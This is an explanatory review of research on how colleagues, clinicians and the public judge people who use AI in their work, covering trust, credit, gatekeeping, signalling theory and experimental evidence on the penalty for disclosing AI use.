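# How experts and the public react to AI-assisted work: trust, credit and gatekeeping

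## Why do we trust experts whose work we cannot check?

People often judge work differently once they learn or suspect that its author had help from artificial intelligence (AI). The work may be a research paper, a medical opinion, a job application or a mathematical proof. People may also change their judgement of the author, or of the author's whole profession. Most cases since late 2022 involve large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write prose, code and proofs on request. An *AI-use penalty* is a lower judgement caused by knowing or believing that someone used AI.

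Whether such a penalty is fair depends partly on what people relied on before AI, which was seldom their own inspection of the work. The Institute of Medicine's *Trust, Honesty, and the Authority of Science* (1995) points out that most formal knowledge of nature reaches the public only through scientists and those who speak for them, and for practical reasons hardly anyone seriously questions it for themselves. The public relies instead on *expert communities*, which are groups, such as a discipline or a profession, whose members judge one another's work and vouch for it to outsiders.

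### Believing on someone else's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) began by listing things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

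Hardwig argued that a belief can be rational even if the believer cannot check the evidence for it. A cardiologist, for example, may have evidence for a claim that her patient lacks. The patient may not have the training to gather that evidence, weigh it or even understand it. But the patient can have good reasons to believe that the cardiologist has good reasons for the claim, and Hardwig held that this is enough to make the patient's belief rational. Anyone who denies this has to accept that people become less rational as their culture learns more, because each person can check a smaller share of what is known.

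When B believes a claim, p, because an expert, A, says so, B's reasons are evidence that A has trained and has done the inquiry p calls for. They add nothing to the case for p itself, and somebody at the end of any chain of such appeals must hold evidence for p. Some philosophers would count B's reasons as evidence for p too. Hardwig replied that it matters little whether we call them evidence, as long as they depend on A's reasons. If A put the question to an LLM and repeated the answer unchecked, B therefore loses the reason for believing p, even if p is true, because A never did the inquiry that B credited to A.

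A layman who insisted on judging everything for himself would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. He can ask other doctors about his cardiologist, but then he relies on another expert to vouch for the one he doubts. He can properly question whether the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig observed that such doubts matter less among peers, who can test the argument itself. News that an expert used AI would probably also matter less to peers. A mathematician who can check a proof line by line has less need to know how its author wrote it than a patient has to know how a doctor reached a diagnosis.

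But experts are peers only over a narrow range. Hardwig's main example was a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment, and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then searched more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors could not have said how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no single member does. He suspected that philosophers would find the second option easier to accept.

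He also thought the horror researchers feel when someone uncovers a fraud in their field was instructive, because it forces them to see how much of their own work rests on results they never verified. In a 1991 sequel, he emphasized the moral side of this dependence. Colleagues rely on one another's honesty as well as their competence, because A's skill will not help B if A is lying.

In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) argues that this dependence need not be trust. He distinguishes trusting a colleague, which means acting on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she reports, from relying on her, which means assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers rely on their best hitters without trusting them to hit, since even the best miss more often than not. Machery discusses a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a postdoctoral fellow's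 original data after exciting early results, and later discovered that the fellow had been making the data up. In Machery's view, she need not stop collaborating or go back to trusting people. She should rely on them when she has cues that actually indicate their competence and intentions.

Both philosophers leave B dependent on evidence about A, so they differ less than they seem to. But Machery's version relies mainly on the cues, and an LLM can now produce many of them.

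### Credit and gatekeeping

Communities supply some of these cues through *credit*, which is recognition for a contribution in the form of authorship, priority, prizes, jobs or citations. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in a 1957 paper on priority disputes, or arguments over who found something first, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over calculus. Scientists give their findings away by publishing them and keep the recognition. Merton blamed the disputes less on scientists' vanity than on the institution of science, which rewards originality. Its norms also call for humility, so scientists should try to be first but not fight over priority when several people announce the same discovery.

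Credit rewards authors for past work and helps strangers decide whom to believe. To find out how mass media affect voters, Hardwig planned to go to a political science department and ask who had done the best work. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about hiring, tenure and grants in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*. Committees look at past output partly to predict future ability, and they predict less accurately when they cannot separate the human contribution from the machine's. Defenders of AI use argue that the method is secondary if the output is better. Chess bans computer help because the game exists to test unaided reasoning, they say, whereas science exists to produce knowledge. This is a fair reason to accept a result, at least where others can verify it, but a poor reason to appoint its author. The mathematicians who argued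 over AI-assisted proofs in autumn 2026 were often arguing about credit both as a reward and as a guide to whom to trust.

The other service communities perform is *gatekeeping*, which means deciding whose work to publish, read or accept as expert. The standard sociological treatment is *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983). It defines boundary-work as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science to draw a social boundary between science and some other activity. The characteristics they select depend on the other activity. For example, John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and public lecturer, described science as empirical and useful when contrasting it with religion, but as abstract and pure when contrasting it with engineering.

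In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists clashed with phrenologists, who claimed to read mental faculties from the shape of the skull. The phrenologists' leader, George Combe, held that anybody could confirm a scientific claim, while the anatomists said only specialists could. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a phrenological section. Physiological psychology later absorbed some phrenological ideas without admitting Combe. Gieryn notes that the anatomists had their reputations and their authority as experts at stake, among other interests, but he does not accuse them of bad faith. Professions that turn on AI users may likewise have interests to protect without acting in bad faith. Labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur" help insiders monopolise authority and resources, but the people given those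 labels may still be wrong, as the phrenologists were.

Andrew Abbott, another sociologist, examined such contests between whole occupations in *The system of professions* (1988). On his account, a profession holds a *jurisdiction*, a set of tasks that it claims as its own, and it loses ground when rivals can do those tasks. According to a review of the book, these contests can start when social or technical change weakens an existing jurisdiction or opens a new niche, as computers did. One profession may then take over another's territory, as psychotherapists did with the clergy, or the two may negotiate a division, as lawyers and accountants did. Abstract knowledge distinguishes a profession from other skilled work. Beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write codes of ethics, but in a passage that *The professions as an object of study* (2008) reproduces, Abbott argued that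 only abstraction lets a group redefine its tasks and "defend them from interlopers". Earlier machines mostly took over routine parts of expert work. An LLM that drafts a legal argument or a proof is doing the abstract part, which, on Abbott's theory, professions most need to keep for themselves.

### How a signal works, and how it stops working

Gatekeepers cannot read everything closely, so they infer quality from *signals*, which are visible features of work such as polish. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Spence (1973) worked out when this is sensible. An employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, but can observe schooling, which applicants choose and which takes money, time and effort. Schooling separates good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones need less money, time or effort to get it. Otherwise, applicants facing the same rewards all get the same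 amount of schooling, and the employer learns nothing from it.

An invented example shows the mechanism in research writing. Suppose readers take polished papers more seriously, and authors would work up to 20 hours for that. A skilled author needs 10 hours to polish a paper, and an unskilled author needs 40. Then an AI system becomes available that can polish either author's paper in one hour.

| Author | Hours to polish before AI | Net gain before AI | Hours to polish with AI | Net gain with AI |
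|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 10 | +10 | 1 | +19 |
| Unskilled | 40 | −20 | 1 | +19 |

Suppose half of all authors are skilled, and before AI only they bother to polish their papers. A reader who sees polish can then conclude that the author is skilled. With AI, everyone polishes, so a polished paper has an even chance of coming from a skilled author, which is what the reader would have guessed without opening it. Readers lose a way of telling authors apart, even if the papers are no worse and no author has lied. Several studies have measured losses of this kind in papers and job applications.

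In Spence's example, the amount of schooling the employer requires must also fall within a certain range to sort workers by productivity. One group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Schooling of y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will stay out of school if 1 > 2 − y\*, so y\* must be above 1. More productive workers will attend if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, so y\* must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and what the employer sees after hiring confirms the belief behind the pay scale.

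If schooling became ten times cheaper for both groups, everyone would clear the old thresholds, but a threshold anywhere between 10 and 20 would sort the workers as well as before. So when a signal becomes easier to produce, a community can sometimes keep it useful by demanding more of it, provided that skilled people can still produce it more easily than others. In the polish example, both kinds of author spend one hour, so no standard of polish will separate them, and readers have to look for something else that is still hard to fake.

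Losing a signal does not hurt everyone. If half the workers in Spence's model belong to each group and nobody can signal, the employer pays them all 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones get 2 minus schooling costs of between 0.5 and 1, so both groups are worse off. Research differs because readers use signals to decide what to read, and without them they would waste more time on the wrong papers. But polish was always partly a signal of fluent English and spare time, so good researchers who had neither may welcome its loss as a signal.

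### Disclosed, suspected and exposed use

It is hard to establish how much AI-assisted work is already in circulation. Castellacci and colleagues report that only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts disclose LLM use, though they describe actual use as widespread. Estimates of undisclosed use vary so much with the detection method that the research system has no reliable measure of it. Readers therefore often have to guess at an author's AI use, and what they know about it affects what they can reasonably conclude.

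A historian might have an LLM summarise several hundred letters for a book. If she says so in the preface, that is *disclosure*, an author's own statement that she used AI and what she used it for. Readers may wonder whether she checked the summaries against the letters, but she has given them no cause to doubt her honesty. If she says nothing and a reviewer thinks the prose sounds machine-made, her use is *suspected*. The reviewer may be right in her case but wrongly suspect another author who used no AI. If a reader goes to the archive, finds that one of the letters does not exist and traces the error to the LLM, that is *exposure*, which means that someone other than the author has discovered her undisclosed AI use. Readers then have reason to question both her competence and her honesty. An experiment that tells participants outright that an author used AI comes closest to disclosure,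 so we may learn little from it about how people treat authors whose AI use is suspected or exposed.

It also matters what other historians come to doubt. If they doubt only the book, they can recheck the letters and salvage or discard it. If they doubt her, they may start to wonder about her earlier books too, though she wrote them before LLMs existed. They may also ask how the publisher and its reviewers let an invented letter through, and think less of the community that vouched for her.

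Trust in a piece of work, in its author and in the author's community can change independently. A reader can accept a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, without knowing anything about its author. People can also trust a community without relying on any one member. *In Trust We Trust* (Levy, 2022), written after hoaxers had slipped bogus papers into academic journals, argues that trust rests on the network of people and institutions that filters out deception. When members of the public hear that doctors have begun to use AI, they mostly have no particular diagnosis to recheck or doctor to blame, so any doubt they feel is about the profession.

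## What happens to people's reputations when colleagues learn they used AI?

People who use AI at work expect their colleagues to think less of them for it, and in most experiments so far they have been right. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) tested both whether people expect this judgment and whether others actually make it, in four experiments with 4,439 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

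In the first study, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with a generative AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) reports that those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone about the tool.

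In the second experiment, 1,215 people read about an employee who had help from AI, help from a coworker or no help, and then rated that employee. They rated the AI user as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two. The AI user and the employee helped by a coworker both had help, so the belief that asking for help shows weakness cannot explain why participants rated the AI user lower.

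### The loss of trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In every one, participants placed less trust in people or firms that disclosed AI use. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it.

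Percentages like these are hard to compare across studies because they depend on how the researchers numbered the scale. A fall from 5 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 7 is 20%, but if the same scale is numbered from 0 to 6, it becomes a fall from 4 to 3, which is 25%. Researchers therefore often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread, and call the result *d*. In a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann showed participants a dismissal letter from a warehouse's managing director to one of their coworkers. Participants who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less than those who saw no mention of AI, with a *d* of 0.46, which researchers usually call a medium effect. The experiment had only 94 participants, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05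 to 0.9, though a replication found the same pattern.

In their 2025 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether people disclosed voluntarily or because of a rule, and even when evaluators already knew that AI was involved. Glessmer (2025), in the blog post *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann (2025)*, notes that students in the grading experiment trusted a teacher who graded with AI less than one who handed the grading to a teaching assistant, so delegation alone evidently doesn't explain the loss of trust.

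Trust fell most when the AI use was exposed, for example by an AI-text detector (software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text). In their essay on the findings, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may still be the better policy. That depends on the chance of getting caught, which is one reason so many authors stay silent.

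### Engineers and doctors judging their own

Most of these participants were judging people outside their own line of work or in imaginary offices. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same snippet of Python code, supposedly written by another engineer with or without AI. Those who thought AI had helped rated the coder's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger when the coder was a woman or an older worker. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, reports a penalty of 6% for men and 13% for women, rising to 26% when men who did not use AI rated women who did.

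These engineers marked the author down even though they could test the code themselves, which Hardwig's point about peers suggests should make the author matter less. Their reaction may be partly sensible, because if AI wrote some of the code, good code is weaker evidence of the engineer's own ability, just as polish became weaker evidence of an author's skill in the earlier example.

But AI weakens that evidence as much for men as for women, so the gap between them needs another explanation. Raters who can learn less from the code may rely on what they already assume about women engineers. Reif and colleagues tested for a gender gap with 384 versions of their employee descriptions, varying age, gender and occupation, and found none. Their online participants rated people in many jobs, so the larger penalty for women may be specific to engineering.

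The *Harvard Business Review* version of the engineers' study (2025) opens with a technology company where only 41% of engineers had tried an AI coding assistant a year after the company introduced it. Acar and colleagues think companies overlook the social reasons for such reluctance. An engineer who expects a lower rating for using the tool has a reason to avoid it, but some of the 59% who had not tried it may have doubted that it would help.

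Doctors were harsher. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a large American hospital system, in August and September 2024. Each read one account of a patient with diabetes being treated by a physician who used no generative AI, used it as the main tool for reaching a decision, or used it to verify a decision.

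| How the physician used generative AI | Clinical skill (out of 7) | Competence (out of 7) | Healthcare experience (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main decision tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

For clinical skill, the gap between the top and bottom rows is a *d* of about 1.5, three times the effect on trust in the warehouse director. The gap between no AI and verification is about 0.6. The clinicians thought much less of a colleague who relied on generative AI, but they rated the tool itself moderately useful for making assessments accurate, giving it 4.30 out of 7, and 4.96 for a version customised to their institution.

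The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and another 123 people started the survey without finishing it, so those who did finish may have had stronger views than most. Yang and colleagues assigned the three accounts at random, so this probably affects how far the result generalises more than the comparison itself. Some of the difference between the two kinds of use has a medical justification. Yang and colleagues point out that a physician who consults AI first may find it harder to think of other diagnoses. One who has already made a plan is less exposed to that bias, but this does not explain why using AI only to verify a plan still lowered the physician's rating by almost a full point. Patients may see the matter differently, but doctors depend on their peers' opinion for referrals.

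### Judgements that cost money

Survey participants lose nothing by giving a low rating, so several researchers have attached money to the judgement. In Reif and colleagues' third experiment, 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate had performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to pick daily users.

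In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) reports a field experiment on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers to sort blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "keyboard". After each answer, workers saw an AI system's answer and could switch to it. The system was right 85% of the time, which no worker could match unaided. The workers knew that an HR specialist would help decide whom to rehire at double pay, and that the specialist had been told to favour those likely to be most accurate on the same task with the same AI.

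Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when the specialist could see only their accuracy, and on 26.2% when the specialist could also see how often they switched. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% because they turned down more good advice without getting better at spotting bad advice. They switched less often to avoid looking dependent on AI, even though the specialist was supposed to reward only accuracy.

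Almog then put 93 of the rehired workers in the specialist's position. Each scored 20 profiles of other returning workers, which listed their accuracy and how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The evaluators would earn 25 cents for every correct answer by the worker they were eventually matched with. They added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 for each percentage point of AI use, so adopting three more AI answers lowered a worker's score slightly more than getting one more answer wrong. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores responded clearly to AI use, 69 penalised it. All of them had done the same job with the same AI and had been watched using it.

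Some people will pay to punish an AI user when they have nothing to gain. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, had one group of people count emojis in five grids for a bonus of up to £1. Some of them could look up an LLM's correct answer. A separate group of 491 people in Britain then received 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the counters' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed five pence.

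On average, participants destroyed about 10% of a counter's bonus when the counter had not used the LLM, which suggests that some people will destroy a stranger's money for little or no reason. They destroyed 14% when the counter had used it for one grid, 25% for three and 36% for all five. Every counter in the comparison had a perfect score. Participants varied considerably, and half destroyed 20% or less even when the LLM had done all five grids.

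### Lazy, incompetent or breaking the rules

Researchers explain these reactions in different ways. Reif, Larrick and Soll base their explanation on how people account for success. In an earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, they argue that AI reduces the effort and ability a task requires, so observers cannot tell how much of either the employee has and assume the employee has little of either.

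Their fourth experiment gives some support to the idea that perceived laziness helps explain the penalty. They asked 1,006 people to judge candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who did not use AI were more likely to think AI users lazy, and those who thought so rated them as worse suited to the job, especially when the task was manual. For the digital task, where AI was clearly useful, AI users were rated slightly higher than non-users. People apparently mind saved effort less when the effort was unnecessary. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes a similar finding by Scott Claessens, Jim Everett and colleagues. People criticised AI users far less for code or schedules than for personal messages, where using AI made the sender seem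 both lazier and less caring.

The clinicians who gave a physician lower ratings for verifying a decision with AI probably thought that a skilled doctor would not need the check. Laziness is a poor explanation, because verifying a decision adds work. The workers in Almog's study seem to have feared a similar judgement. He let them choose whether their public feedback would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. Of the workers who expected the feedback to mention how much they had used AI, 25.8% chose confidence, compared with 11.9% of those whose AI use stayed private.

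Incompetence, in turn, does little to explain why people paid to destroy the emoji counters' bonuses, since the counters had got everything right and nobody was considering them for another job. Niszczota and Grützner think participants were punishing people for collecting money they had not worked for, which fits the fact that punishment rose with each extra grid. But participants rated heavier users as both lazier and less competent, and the two ratings were associated with more punishment to a similar degree, so they do not show which one led to it.

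Schilke and Reimann prefer a broader explanation, *legitimacy*, the perception that someone's conduct is appropriate in its setting. They argue that people assume a human does the writing and thinking, and that disclosing AI use shows someone has departed from this expectation. According to Glessmer's notes, people trusted an AI user even less than an AI system doing the same job alone, which supports this explanation. If evaluators were worried only about machine errors, adding a human should not have lowered their trust.

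In their 2026 article, Schilke and Reimann divide legitimacy into typicality (whether people normally do the job this way), commitment and authenticity. They first asked 130 people about an HR manager who shortlisted job applicants with ChatGPT. The 76 who had concerns complained that it was not common practice, that she was "taking the easy route" and that it seemed insincere. The warehouse experiment then showed that disclosure lowered ratings on all three measures as well as trust. Schilke and Reimann believe that people notice the unusual behaviour first and then start to question commitment and sincerity. They acknowledge that they measured these perceptions but did not manipulate them separately, so the experiment cannot establish that order.

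Their explanation also overlaps with its rivals. "Taking the easy route" is another way of describing laziness, so evidence that a perceived lack of commitment drives the loss of trust is partly evidence for the laziness explanation. But the legitimacy explanation also predicts that if people object to AI use because it is unusual, they should object less as it becomes normal. Neither laziness nor incompetence implies that, at least for tasks where people still value the effort or the skill.

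### Colleagues who know each other

Nearly all of these evaluators were judging a stranger, often from a few lines of text in which AI use was the most noticeable fact. Reif told Dolan she could not say what would happen if an employee long known for hard work started using AI, and that the penalty might well be smaller. Schilke and Reimann also limit their conclusions to first encounters.

The penalty is probably smaller among people who know each other. A manager who has watched an employee solve difficult problems for ten years learns little about that employee's ability from one AI-assisted report. With a new colleague, the manager has little other evidence. If so, the people with the most to lose are newcomers, applicants and anyone whose readers don't already know them, which includes most people who write research papers.

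Almog tried to test this by telling some workers that the HR specialist had heard about their strong record on the platform. They still avoided the AI as much as the others whose use was visible. Some said the praise had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. But a general assurance about a group of freelancers is a weak substitute for years of working together. The result also concerns only what workers feared, since Almog did not vary what evaluators knew when they scored the profiles.

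Real colleagues can also penalise someone in ways a rating scale doesn't measure. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) considers whether they become less willing to help. It argues that coworkers may think an AI user has put in less effort, even where the organisation encourages AI. Coworkers can withhold help repeatedly, so a modest drop in their opinion of someone could do more harm than a single bad rating.

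### Is the penalty shrinking?

The clinicians answered in 2024, and the other early experiments were also run when fewer people used AI at work. If the penalty comes from unfamiliarity, it should already be fading, and frequent users should be more forgiving. The evidence on frequent users is mixed. Duke University's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a summary of Reif, Larrick and Soll's research, reports that the bias disappears among evaluators who often use AI. Niszczota and Grützner found that regular LLM users also punished heavier use, but their punishment rose less steeply as use increased. Reimann, by contrast, told Ober that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it frequently, and Almog's evaluators penalised AI use even though they had worked with the same AI in their first job.

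The results may differ partly because the studies asked different questions. A hiring manager who uses AI daily may expect another daily user to perform well, but still hesitate to trust someone who gives AI a task they were supposed to do themselves. In Schilke and Reimann's combined analysis of their 13 experiments, favourable attitudes to technology and a belief that AI is accurate reduced the loss of trust but didn't eliminate it. Someone can use AI often without holding either view.

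How far the penalty for using AI falls as use spreads depends on whether new users judge colleagues as existing users do. Suppose, for illustration, that non-users mark an AI user down by 10 points and frequent users do not mark them down at all. If the share of frequent users in a workplace rises from 30% to 80%, and new users judge like existing ones, the average penalty falls from 7 points to 2. But new users may judge differently. Early users probably chose AI because they already liked it, whereas someone whose employer insists on it may use it every day and still think it is for lazy people. The penalty would then fall much more slowly than use rises.

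Evidence from 2026 suggests that the penalty has persisted so far. Atlassian, a workplace software company, ran an experiment in which participants rated a colleague's effort, competence and laziness, and said how willing they were to recommend that colleague for a prominent project. Participants also described their own team's attitude to AI, from "prohibited" to "celebrated". The company published the experiment alongside a survey of 1,006 American office workers from April and May 2026, under the title *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*. Atlassian used a different task and different questions from the earlier researchers, so its study is little help in judging whether the penalty has shrunk. Judging that would require repeating one of the older experiments with the same wording and the same kind of participants.

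People may also come to be judged less for using AI and more for how they use it. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026), a study of how people react to coworkers who perform well with AI, argues that whether someone uses AI becomes a weaker cue as the tools become standard, and that people also respond to what a coworker produces with them. A manager whose whole team uses AI cannot single anyone out for using it, but can still think less of someone who had it write a condolence note or accepted its decision without checking it.

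## Does the public trust scientists and doctors less when they use AI?

Taxpayers and patients, unlike an expert's colleagues, can rarely check the work they depend on. If they hear that a scientist or doctor used AI, that may be one of the few things they know about how the person reached a result. Many then trust the expert less, but their reaction depends largely on what they think the AI did. In one experiment, some uses of AI raised trust.

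### Research that taxpayers fund

Most people in most countries trust scientists, according to *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people. Using generative AI seems to put some of that trust at risk. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research*, a nationally representative UK survey of 1,465 people, found that 77% supported public funding of scientific research in general, but only 42% supported it when the research involved generative AI. Between 34% and 40% said they would trust the science and the scientists less if the researchers had used generative AI.

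Most respondents did not say that AI would lower their trust, and someone who stops supporting a kind of research may be unsure about it rather than opposed. But a fall of 35 percentage points is large for a public that otherwise views science favorably.

Support fell most among scientifically literate, politically liberal, younger and female respondents. This fits poorly with the idea that the public objects to AI-assisted research because it doesn't understand research. People who know more about science may have a clearer idea of what can go wrong, but their support may also have fallen further because it started higher. For example, if 90% of scientifically literate people and 60% of everyone else supported public funding, and the use of AI reduced support to 45% in both groups, support would fall by 45 points in the first group and 15 in the second, even though both groups would then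 view AI-assisted research the same way.

All this concerns scientists in any field who use AI. Separate research covers how people see scientists who study AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. Someone can have that worry about AI scientists and still not object to a biologist using AI to analyse data.

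Public dislike of AI in research goes back at least to the months after ChatGPT's release. In *Judgments of research co-created by generative AI* (Niszczota and Conway, 2023), 402 Americans rated a distinguished senior researcher who had delegated part of a project and thanked the helper in the acknowledgements. About half were told that the helper was a PhD student with two years' experience in the area, and the rest that it was an LLM such as ChatGPT. Participants found delegating to the LLM less morally acceptable (*d* = −0.78), trusted the researcher who did so less to oversee future projects (*d* = −0.80), and expected the results to be less accurate (*d* = −0.85). These effects are large, well above the one that Schilke and Reimann found for the warehouse director's letter.

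The participants judged five stages of research separately and thought an LLM was a worse helper than a student at every stage. They objected least when it analysed the statistical results (*d* of about −0.5) and most when it tested and interpreted the theory (about −0.8), so they distinguished somewhat between calculation and judgement.

Every participant rated a researcher who had delegated something, so a general dislike of delegation cannot explain the gap. The comparison may even understate the gap. Niszczota and Conway point out that a student who did this much would normally deserve authorship, so some participants may have marked the researcher down for only thanking the student.

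Moral acceptability, trust and expected accuracy were strongly correlated, at about 0.8. People may have thought it wrong to use an LLM because they expected it to produce bad science. That was a reasonable expectation in early 2023, when LLMs were far weaker than they are now, and only 38% of the participants had ever used ChatGPT. If that is why they objected, the moral objection should fade as people see AI do good research. But it could also be that people who dislike the idea of AI in science assume its results must be poor, in which case better results would change fewer minds.

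### Doctors who advertise their AI

In medicine, researchers have tested smaller and more specific uses of AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor, like those on billboards or social media. One version did not mention AI. In the others, the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

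| AI use in the advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Mentioning any of the three uses of AI lowered every rating, and the effects did not differ significantly between uses. They were fairly small (*d* = 0.16 to 0.41). The Johns Hopkins clinicians were much harsher on a colleague who relied on generative AI.

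Participants also thought a doctor who uses AI for paperwork was less competent and less empathetic. This result is the hardest to explain, because such a doctor has not handed over any medical judgement and might even have more time for patients. Fear of a wrong diagnosis therefore cannot be the only reason for the lower ratings. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may also worry about data protection, rising costs and seeing less of their doctor, but did not ask participants for their reasons.

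In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 1,030 Americans each looked at three advertisements for practices that either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or never did. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment, recommend the doctor to a friend or follow the treatment plan. They were also more inclined to want a second opinion, and would not travel as far, wait as long or pay as much to see those doctors.

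The drop in willingness to book is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.55, compared with about 0.4 for diagnostic or therapeutic AI in the 2025 experiment. The later experiment compared doctors who use AI with a doctor who promised never to use it, and that promise may have increased the drop by appealing to people who dislike AI. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that Americans turned against medical AI in the ten months between the experiments. Most real doctors say nothing about AI, so the 2025 figures are probably a better guide to what a doctor loses by mentioning it.

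The penalty did not depend reliably on the doctor's gender, age or race (Black, White or Asian). Among engineers, by contrast, Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for women than for men. Participants under 45, however, penalised AI use more than older participants did on every measure except the wish for a second opinion. Reis and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirming, but it agrees with the UK funding survey, where younger people also reacted more strongly. Reis and colleagues suggest that younger people may know more about AI's limitations.

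### What the doctor does with the AI

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, described whole consultations, which gave participants much more detail about the doctor's work than an advertisement would. In two experiments, people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor, for example for a detached retina or a glaucoma check. Depending on the version, the doctor worked without AI, used software that only highlighted features of the retinal images, or used software that also suggested a diagnosis.

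In the first experiment, with 489 participants, trust in the medical decision averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI and 5.37 when the software only highlighted features, not a significant difference. When the software suggested a diagnosis, trust fell to 5.00. Many participants wrote that they were afraid the doctor would simply go along with the suggestion. Some proposed that the doctor settle on a diagnosis before looking at the AI's answer.

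Schaffernak and colleagues tested that remedy on another 570 people, and it worked. Trust was 4.87 when the doctor looked at the AI's suggested diagnosis together with the images, but 5.35 when the doctor formed an opinion first. Without AI it was 5.17, so using AI after reaching a conclusion did not reduce trust. When the software only highlighted features, trust rose to about 5.5, significantly higher than without AI. That increase appeared in only one of the two experiments, but it shows that people don't automatically trust a doctor less for using AI.

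The Johns Hopkins clinicians, by contrast, rated a colleague lower even for using AI as a check. They were rating the doctor's skill, but a patient may care more about whether the diagnosis is right, and a second independent opinion makes that more likely.

Most of the German participants were employees studying part-time, with an average age of about 25, and around 70% were women. Few of them would have had glaucoma. Real patients also might not notice whether a doctor consulted the images or the software first. In the second experiment, more than a fifth of respondents could not correctly report how the doctor had used AI. The main analysis excluded them, but the pattern was the same when they were included.

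Patients who discuss AI at length are often relaxed about doctors using it. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) reports on online focus groups with 42 American patients. Participants generally said that a doctor's use of AI would not change their opinion of the doctor. One described AI as "a technologically enhanced tool" that a doctor would use alongside experience. Many saw its use as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. One participant, who was often surprised to have read research that a clinician had not, expected to think more highly of a doctor who used AI. Most would also not think less of a doctor who overruled the AI, as long as the doctor could explain why.

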